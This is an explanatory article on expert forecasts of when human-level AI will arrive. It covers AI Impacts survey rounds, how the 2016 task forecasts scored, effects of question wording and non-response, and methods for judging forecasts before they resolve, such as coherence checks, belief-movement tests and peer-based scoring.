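AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when human-level AI will arrive. The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple computer code, and the dates for some of those forecasts have now passed. AI Impacts also worded the same questions differently for randomly chosen groups.

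### Four rounds of the same question

The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents had to say when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Another question asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

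| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The response rates for the first two rounds come from Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* in the magazine Asterisk. In those rounds AI Impacts invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 18,459 of its 20,066 email addresses worked.

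AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 round. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, puts the 2023 date 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies that the 2022 date was 2060.

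The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in little over a year. ChatGPT was released during that time and may well have changed researchers' minds. But AI Impacts also invited authors from more venues in 2023, so part of the change could come from surveying different people.

### How three answers become one date

The survey's date of 2042 is calculated from the responses, so it need not be an answer that any respondent gave. Half the respondents, chosen at random, give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50 years for most other events). AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. It then averages the curves' probabilities for each year and publishes the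 year in which the average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve can match any two of a respondent's points exactly, but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method minimizes squared differences between probabilities, so an error of 5 percentage points counts the same near 99% as near 50%. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, but this hardly changed the combined result.

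The choice between mean and median makes more difference. Suppose five people give HLMI a 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving by some date. The mean is 42% and the median is 20%. Adamczewski uses the median but has very little confidence that it is better. He also combines the answers about HLMI with those about occupations, because journalists usually report only the HLMI date. The table shows his figures for the 2023 round.

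| Answers used | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

An analyst can therefore move the main date from 2047 to 2073 without collecting any new answers. Respondents also disagreed strongly, which none of these dates show. The middle half of their estimates of the chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. In 2016, more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, although the answers varied widely.

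### How the 2016 task forecasts turned out

Levermore (2023) scored the 32 task forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year. Levermore therefore treated whatever laboratories had publicly achieved by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier, and tested the forecasts for that earlier date, five and a half years after the survey.

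He used the median answers of respondents who named years, and rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability. If the median answers for a task were a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10, he counted the forecast as 10%. He rounded forecasts below 10% up to 10%.

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

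The average Brier score is (6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01)/32 = 0.21. Levermore also estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that 10 were. He concluded that they had forecast fairly well.

A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but giving every task a 31% chance, the share that succeeded, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers could not have known that share in advance, so getting the overall pace about right was an achievement, though they were worse at distinguishing the tasks that would succeed from those that would not.

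Levermore thought that his rounding had made the researchers look worse than they were. Linear interpolation between the stated points gives a probability for each task at five and a half years. With these probabilities, the expected number of successes is 9.2, close to his estimate, but the Brier score is 0.22, so the rounding did not make the researchers look much less skilled than they were. The forecasts average 37% for the tasks that succeeded and 25% for those that did not.

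He also tested whether different dates would have scored better. The original dates had the best (lowest) score, 0.21. Making every date 1.2 times as far away raised the score to 0.25, and 1.5 times as far away raised it to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures). Bringing the dates closer by the same factors raised it to 0.24 and 0.29. These differences depend on very few tasks. For example, bringing the dates closer by a factor of 1.2 raises the forecast that AI would beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds from 50% to 90%. AI had not done this, so the change in that one forecast accounts for more than half of the increase from 0.21 to 0.24.

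The verdicts are uncertain too. Levermore was 90% confident that the number of achieved tasks was between 7 and 15. Changing one verdict from no to yes on a task with a 10% forecast would raise the average score by 0.025. His group of 90% forecasts had only one task, winning the World Series of Poker, so the data can't show whether the researchers were overconfident when they were nearly sure.

### Why another count looked better

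Alexander counted eleven tasks as achieved, and Levermore counted ten. They disagreed only about writing a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Alexander dated that to 2023, the year by which the researchers had given it a 50% chance. He reports that the researchers were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and he calls their accuracy "mind-boggling".

The forecasts look less impressive in his own table. Nine tasks had 50% dates before 2023. AI won at poker on time, achieved three others up to a year late, and had not achieved the remaining five. It achieved six other tasks four or five years early. The researchers expected games and laundry too soon and writing, coding and answering questions too late, and these errors roughly cancelled out.

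Alexander also says that only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' confidence range. That range ran from the 10% date to the 90% date, so it should contain 80% of outcomes, not the 90% he mentions. By 2023 the 90% date had passed for only three tasks, so only those three could have missed the range by being late.

The forecasts from the 2022 round were much less accurate. Alexander found that AI had achieved nine of the tasks before the new 50% dates. None could have come after them, because the earliest of those dates was 2024 and his list stops in 2023. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. ChatGPT was released three months after the survey ended and achieved five tasks that the median respondents had placed four to ten years away.

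Some of the 2022 forecasts were already wrong when people made them. The median forecast for the poker milestone was 2027, but a program called Pluribus had reached it in 2019. AI Impacts had kept tasks that AI had already achieved so that the questions would match the 2016 ones, and including them may have confused respondents. That can't explain the errors about tasks ChatGPT later achieved, because AI had not yet achieved them during the survey.

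Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty, whatever the current year. If they did only that, the 50% dates would have been six years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one. If they held firm opinions and had learned nothing new, the dates would not have changed. The typical date moved three years later, halfway between these. The 2016 answers may have been accurate partly because "about six years" happened to suit essays and similar tasks then. This habit doesn't explain the HLMI answers, since that date barely changed.

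### The ten-year probabilities

The other half of the 2016 respondents gave the chance of each task becoming feasible within ten years. Their answers can now be checked, because the deadline passed in mid-2026. Levermore left these answers out because the ten years were not yet over.

The median answers from this half, added up over the 32 tasks, imply about 13 successes by mid-2026. Straight lines through the dates from the first half imply about 18. AI Impacts divided the respondents at random, so the wording probably explains most of the gap. The next table shows both sets of forecasts for mid-2026 for the eleven tasks that Alexander considers achieved by 2023.

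| Task | Chance, asked directly | Chance implied by stated dates |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | at least 90% |
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 65% | 50% |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into groups | 50% | at least 90% |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 50% | 90% |
| Answer simple factual questions | 50% | 90% |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 50% |
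| Write simple Python code | 50% | 50% |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | 50% |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 40% | 50% |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 30% | 50% |
| Write a high-school history essay | 25% | 65% |

Counting "at least 90%" as 90%, the forecasts implied by dates have an average Brier score of 0.15 on these tasks, and the direct forecasts have 0.28. But AI achieved all of these tasks, so scoring only them favours higher probabilities. If AI had achieved none of the other 21 tasks by the deadline, the direct forecasts would have the better score over the full list, 0.22 compared with 0.28. That is an extreme assumption, given how much AI has improved since 2023. The two sets of forecasts would score about the same if AI had achieved roughly six of those 21 tasks, assuming the six were of average difficulty.

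A full rescoring will also have to wait before marking some tasks "no". A task counts as feasible in mid-2026 if a laboratory could have done it within the following year, so a "no" is safer if nobody has done the task by mid-2027 than if nobody had done it by mid-2026.

### Different questions, different dates

The same difference appears in the answers about HLMI. In 2016, the median respondent asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving named one 40 years ahead. The median respondent asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. In Adamczewski's data from 2023, asking for a year produced a 50% chance within 20 years, while asking for a chance produced 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

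AI Impacts says that forecasts are consistently later when respondents are asked for a probability instead of a year. Levermore checked ten of the 2016 tasks and disagreed that the effect was consistent, and the full table supports him. For fifteen tasks, respondents asked for a year put the 50% chance exactly ten years ahead. Those asked for a probability gave less than 50% within ten years for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three. Asking for a probability did produce later dates for HLMI and most specific occupations.

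Asking about occupations instead of HLMI changes the answers far more. In 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation was 90 years away, compared with 40 for HLMI. Respondents asked for the probability within 20 years gave 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for all occupations. In the latest round, the two 50% dates are 56 years apart.

The order of these dates makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. HLMI should therefore not arrive before all occupations can be automated. The 2016 respondents even expected HLMI ten years before machines could replace AI researchers.

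The way AI Impacts asked about occupations may explain part of the gap. Respondents first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and said when that would happen, before answering about all occupations. Someone who has just thought of a job that machines might not do for a century is unlikely to say that every job could be automated in forty years. According to Portfolio, the report on the latest round says the reason for the large gap is unclear, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

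Alexander offers a more general explanation. Many respondents had designed a vision program or taught a robot arm to assemble cars, and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. People without a settled opinion make one up when asked, so small changes in the question can have large effects.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

Answers that differ this much can't all be well calibrated. Suppose researchers forecast many events like HLMI, and one wording always produced 50% where the other produced 30%. If 40% of the events happened, both wordings would be off by 10 percentage points. At any other frequency, at least one would be off by more.

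The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is worse. In the 2023 round, the forecast probability of HLMI reached 50% in 2047, while the probability for all occupations did not reach 20% until 2051. If HLMI implies that machines can do every occupation, the true chance for occupations can't be lower than the true chance for HLMI. The errors in the two forecasts for 2047 must then add up to at least 30 points, so at least one forecast is off by 15 or more, but the arrival of HLMI won't show which one.

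Surveying another thousand researchers would not bring the two dates closer together, because averaging removes only errors that differ between respondents, and everyone who reads the same question sees the same wording.

An analyst can also average across wordings. If one wording gives 50% and another gives 30%, the average is 40%, which is at most 10 points off if the true probability lies between them. If the true probability is 70%, the average is off by 30 points, while the higher answer alone is off by 20. Adamczewski's combined date of 2073 works the same way. Averaging avoids relying entirely on the worse question, but an analyst can't tell from the answers alone whether the truth lies between them.

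Changes between survey rounds may be more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. If the wording shifts the answers by a similar amount each time, comparing two rounds largely cancels the shift. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 17 or 18 years earlier and the date for all occupations 66 years earlier. The adviser can be fairly confident that the researchers who replied had come to expect faster progress, even though he can't tell which of the two dates to use.

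### Who replies

Low response rates leave a lot of room for bias. Suppose 10% of invited researchers reply, and half of those expect HLMI by a given date. The share of all invited researchers who expect it by then could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Grace argues that the actual bias is small. AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders and describes the topic in vague terms, such as "the future of AI progress" in 2023. That year, about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Other surveys do worse, including a similar one with a response rate of 4%. But most of her evidence concerns answers about human extinction, and a sample could be representative on that subject but not on dates.

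AI Impacts also looked up details about people who did not reply in 2023. Women were only 66% as likely as the average researcher to take part, but they made up about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part. In 2016, the combined forecast of respondents educated in Asia was 30 years until HLMI, compared with 74 for those educated in North America. A representative sample of the invited researchers would therefore probably give a somewhat earlier date.

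Even if everyone invited responded, the survey would cover only people who publish at the chosen venues. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest round, because those companies now publish less there. If those staff expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than a broader sample would give. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

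The choice of respondents can shift a survey's median forecast as much as many years of news. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for HLMI in AI Digest's open survey was 2030. That is twelve years earlier than the 2042 given by the researchers AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time, using a similar definition. Neither date can be taken as the view of experts in general.

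The answers from December 2024 were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The forecast date for HLMI had earlier moved by 12 or 13 years in less time, so researchers' views may have changed considerably by publication. In 2028 the answers will be more than three years old, and the adviser would need a newer survey to know what AI researchers expect then.

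## Tests that need no outcome: coherence, movement and peer judgement

Before 2042, the adviser can check whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other and whether she revises them reasonably. Some researchers have also tried to reward forecasts before the event by comparing them with other people's judgements.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2042. These probabilities are incoherent, so a bettor who knows nothing about AI can take money from her if she will trade at her own odds. He buys a ticket from her for 20 cents that pays $1 if human-level AI arrives by 2042, and sells her one for 30 cents that pays $1 if it arrives by 2035. He is now 10 cents ahead, and he keeps that money whatever happens. If human-level AI arrives by 2035, both tickets pay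 and the payments cancel out. If it arrives between 2036 and 2042, only his ticket pays, and he gains another dollar. Otherwise, neither ticket pays.

Few forecasters would make this mistake with the two dates side by side, but errors with conditional probabilities are harder to notice. The adviser's forecaster gives 10% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2042. Suppose he asks for her probability of arrival by the end of 2042 if there has been no arrival by the end of 2030 and she has learned nothing else, and she answers "still 50%". Her forecasts imply a 40% chance of arrival from 2031 to 2042 and a 90% chance of no arrival by the end of 2030, so the coherent answer is 40/90, or about 44%.

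People also give different answers when the same question is worded differently. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a survey in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

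### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether AI systems with more coherent forecasts were also more accurate. They used ten rules of probability and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee himself against a simple automated market that used the system's probabilities as its prices. If the system gives an event probability *a* and its opposite probability *b*, the guaranteed profit is

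−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

This measure is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it is 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by 10 points, it is 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100% because a small change in probability there changes the odds a lot. Paleka and colleagues also used a statistical measure that allows for some random variation in a system's answers.

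The outcomes came from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 generated from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the forecasting models' training data ended. A language model then combined the questions into logically related groups. The forecasters were eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without instructions to reason step by step. The table shows the correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score for some of the checks. A positive figure means the less consistent systems tended to be less accurate.

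| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) and P(not A) add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the statistical measure, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The check on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions and both measures, so its success is unlikely to be pure luck. The requirement that probabilities add up to 100% is much simpler, and on the news questions the systems that violated it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

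Part of the correlation arises because a model that does well on one task tends to do well on others. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, only a little lower than the combined figures in the table. They also used a small sample of models and left out any that scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

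Making forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In a further experiment, Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, then adjusted its answers so that nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rule used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A forecaster can also pass some checks perfectly by always saying 50%. She gives an event and its opposite 50% each, and her answer never changes with the wording. She fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of "A and B". Her first two answers multiply to 25%, but she gives "A and B" 50%.

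To test longer horizons, Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028 and turned them into 3,000 consistency checks. Anyone can use these checks now to compare AI forecasters. Once the questions resolve, researchers can find out whether the more consistent systems were also more accurate several years ahead, which the results from mid-2024 can't show.

*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, a system that forecasts the same open question repeatedly and compares its latest forecast and reasoning with its earlier ones. If new evidence shows that it overlooked a factor, it writes an instruction to track that factor next time. The system scored well on two sets of real-world questions, and a controlled comparison suggested that the instructions helped more than forecasting again without them.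 Milkyway is a way to improve forecasts before questions resolve, not a test of coherence, and it was tested on benchmarks that release new questions every day or week.

Coherence checks rule out few forecasts. The forecaster's probabilities of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2042 and 90% by 2080 are coherent, but so are a sceptic's 1%, 5% and 20% for the same dates. A bettor who knows nothing about AI can't exploit either set. The adviser should use coherence checks to find careless forecasters, and take any incoherent answer back to the forecaster, who may have misunderstood the question.

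### How a probability should move

A rational forecaster can't expect her probability for a fixed event to rise or fall on average. If she expected to raise it next year, she would already have a reason to raise it now. Suppose she gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it arrives by the end of 2030, her probability for 2042 will rise to 100%. If it doesn't, and there is no other news, her probability will fall to 44.4%. The weighted average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4% = 50%, which is her current probability.

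Augenblick and Rabin turned this principle into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so forecasters who revise their probabilities a lot should, on average, become more certain.

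The proof is short. If she revises her probability from *p* to *q*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

She knows *p* before the revision, and the average of *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Each case has a 50% chance, so expected movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

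### Why one series of forecasts proves little

Suppose a forecaster's yearly probabilities for human-level AI by 2042 are 30%, 50%, 35% and 45%. The movement is 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0725. Uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.2475, so the reduction is −0.0375.

This could still be rational. The two quantities have to be equal only on average over everything she might have learned, and good evidence sometimes leaves a forecaster less certain than before. Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit on how much a rational forecaster's probability is likely to move before a question resolves. If she starts at 30%, her total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.5. To reach that, she would have to swing between 30% and 50% more than sixty times.

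Too little movement is impossible to detect from one series of forecasts. Suppose human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 4.2%, which makes 50% over 16 years. If it doesn't arrive, a rational forecaster will lower her probability of arrival by 2042 by two to four percentage points each year until it reaches zero. Her total movement will be only about 0.016, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.25. Her forecasts seem to drift predictably downwards, but there was also a 50% chance that her probability would jump to 100% at some point.

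The adviser therefore has to pool many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, as a rule of thumb, using their main test only if total movement across the data is at least 3. Expected movement on a resolved question equals its initial uncertainty, so reaching 3 takes about 12 questions that start at 50%, or about 33 that start at 10%. The questions should also be independent, so tracking all three of the forecaster's dates adds little.

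Augenblick and Rabin studied forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved unusually far on one event tended to do the same on others, which suggests a lasting habit. Random errors in stating probabilities would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess movement. Sports prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved about as much as they should once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

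Both overreacting to news and neglecting earlier evidence can cause excess movement. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people forecasting AI do the same, they will revise too much after each routine model release and too little after a breakthrough.

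The test also misses some serious errors. At 50%, the term 2*p* − 1 is zero, so the test can't detect bias in the next revision. A forecaster who predictably moved from 50% to 75% on every question would add 0.0625 to both movement and uncertainty reduction. Someone who updates perfectly according to a mistaken theory of AI progress can also pass, at least until outcomes arrive.

### When a median date moves later

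Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general AI" system, one that passes a stated set of tests, will become publicly known. In the roughly 11 months between August 2025 and July 2026, the community's median date moved about 16 months later, to August 2028. A median date can move later even if every forecaster is perfectly rational, because each month without such a system rules out some of the early dates. The shift alone therefore doesn't show that the forecasters had been too optimistic or should have seen it coming.

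How fast it moves depends on the shape of the forecast. The table compares three forecasts whose medians are all ten years away, for the case where the event doesn't happen and there is no other news.

| Shape of the forecast | Median moves later in 11 months by |
|---|---|
| Probability spread evenly over the next 20 years | 5.5 months |
| Constant chance each year | 11 months |
| Chance falls the longer the event fails to arrive* | 22 months |

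*The probability of no arrival within *t* years is 10/(10 + *t*).

With a constant yearly chance, the median stays the same distance away, so it moves one year later for every year of non-arrival. The Metaculus median moved about five months further than that. The difference could be explained by a falling chance of arrival, discouraging news, a change in who was forecasting, or a stricter reading of the tests. Non-arrival alone can never move a median earlier, so it can't explain why AI Impacts' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

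Augenblick and Rabin's test can't settle the matter because it works on probabilities. They prove that unless one knows how widely the possible values are spread, even wild swings in an expected value could be a likely result of rational updating. A forecaster who slightly changes the probability of a date centuries away can move the expected arrival date by decades. When the spread is known, the expected movement in the expected value must equal the expected reduction in variance. A median doesn't have to obey this rule because it isn't an expected value.

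Tracking the probability of arrival by a fixed date is better. As a rough illustration, suppose the community's forecast in August 2025 had a constant monthly chance of arrival and a median 20 months away. The probability of arrival by August 2028 was then 71%. After 11 months of non-arrival, it should have fallen to 58%, but the later median implies it fell to 50%. Non-arrival would then account for 13 points of the 21-point drop, leaving 8 for other causes. Even with the community's real probability curves, this would be a single series of forecasts from a changing crowd, so it couldn't show that the forecasters were irrational.

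### Paying forecasters for agreement

An organiser who wants to reward forecasts before the event can replace the missing outcome with other people's judgement. In proxy scoring, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues developed in 2017, the replacement is a crowd's forecast, *r*. Under a Brier-type rule the penalty for stating *f* is (*f* − *r*)², and its expected value is

(*f* − expected *r*)² + variance of *r*

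The forecaster does best by stating the probability she expects the crowd to state. If she believes 50% but expects the crowd to say 30%, she does best by saying 30%. Stating her true belief is therefore her best choice only if she expects the crowd to be right on average, given everything she knows.

Ezra Karger and his co-authors proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. An organiser pays the members of two groups to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone in the other group is trying to forecast accurately from similar information, a member's best prediction of their median is her own honest estimate. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to do something else. But if everyone expects the other group to say 50%, saying 50% is also an equilibrium, and the forecasts then contain no information about the event.

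In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, each person gives an opinion and predicts how many others hold each opinion. People score higher if their predictions are accurate and if their opinion is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of researchers say that AGI will arrive by 2040, but on average they predicted that 25% would say so. Each of the 40% scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for their opinion, while those who disagreed score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who gives her real opinion can expect it to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there are many respondents who start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen.

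The proposal by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combines payment with a way of pooling information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all previous forecasts and state their own. After each forecast the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome, and earlier participants earn more the further they moved the market towards it. For a final forecast *r*, someone who changed the market's probability from *p* to *q* earns

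*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Someone who raises the probability from 30% to 40% earns 0.067 if the final forecast is 50%, and loses 0.022 if it is 30%.

A forecaster can influence the last forecast by exaggerating. The scheme therefore gives the last few participants a flat fee and scores the others only against someone who came much later and has seen a lot of new information, so an early exaggeration should hardly affect the final forecast. Suppose each participant has one independent clue that is right 70% of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 45 further clues are enough to keep the final forecast a participant expects within one percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reports.

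They prove that honesty is an equilibrium under strict assumptions. Participants must be rational, indifferent to risk and share the same prior beliefs, and their clues must be independent of one another given the true answer. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and benchmark results, so 45 of them may have far fewer than 45 independent clues. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but nobody earns anything in it because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

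There is little evidence that these methods work in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the test results for earlier peer-based methods as limited and mixed, and say the most important next step is to test their own. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. Those prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. But the traders had expected to be paid according to real outcomes, so this doesn't show that a market works when traders know that its prices alone will decide their payments.

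None of these methods can correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose all but one of the forecasters rely on the same misleading benchmark and give AGI a 60% chance by some date, while the one who has noticed the flaw believes 20%. Under proxy scoring, her penalty is 0.16 if she reports 20% and zero if she reports 60%. In a self-resolving market, she loses 0.38 by moving the probability from 60% to 20% if later participants move it back. The truth serum might reward her if her doubts were more common than people expected, but it would also reward a mistake that was more common than expected.

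### Predicting other people in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried this kind of measure on a large scale by asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants who predicted these best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute is testing whether skill at such predictions is an early sign of who makes reliable long-range forecasts.

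If accurate predictions of other people's forecasts are a reliable sign of good judgement, the result is a reason to give more weight to lower estimates of AI risk. But someone whose views are close to the average can predict others well by assuming that they agree with her. By the end of the tournament, superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates, also outnumbered the experts. The questions resolved so far don't settle the matter, since accuracy on them was almost uncorrelated with estimates of risk.

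### The panel's "rapid progress" question

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses peer judgement to resolve a question about the state of AI at the end of 2030. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match then. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer and completes years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

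The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but 23% was a forecast of a share of votes. In an example from the 2025 critique, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

titotal, a pseudonymous writer, worked through an example in December 2025. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it if not. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

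0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

This is the probability of a collective verdict, but the survey asked for a share of panelists. If 90% of members would vote "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, the expected share is also 36%. The institute scores by squared error, which makes 36% the best answer. If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

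The same calculation can also infer an expert's belief from her forecast. With these voting rates, an expert who forecast a 23% share would believe that rapid progress had a 4% chance. If she expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, she would put that chance at 23%. The published answer fits either belief, so nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from it without knowing how they expected the panel to vote.

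Some panelists probably didn't answer the question the survey asked. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and one superforecaster admitted he had misread the question. Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of day-long freelance programming jobs. A co-author of the report replied that the slow scenario would also be the "best matching" one if progress were slower than it describes, and agreed that the report should have said so.

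After the criticism, the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while anyone can count votes and reward accurate forecasts. Karger, who works at the institute, gave the example of Bob, a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens but can still be useful if he accurately forecasts his colleagues' votes. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

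titotal accepted that scoreable questions are valuable, and that this was one question out of 18. But one answer can't separate what Bob thinks about AI from what he thinks about his colleagues. titotal's solution is to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, and then ask a separate question about the panel's vote. The institute could score the second answer in 2030, and readers would still learn what the experts believed.

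### The panel's dates for AGI

In June 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AGI here means AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

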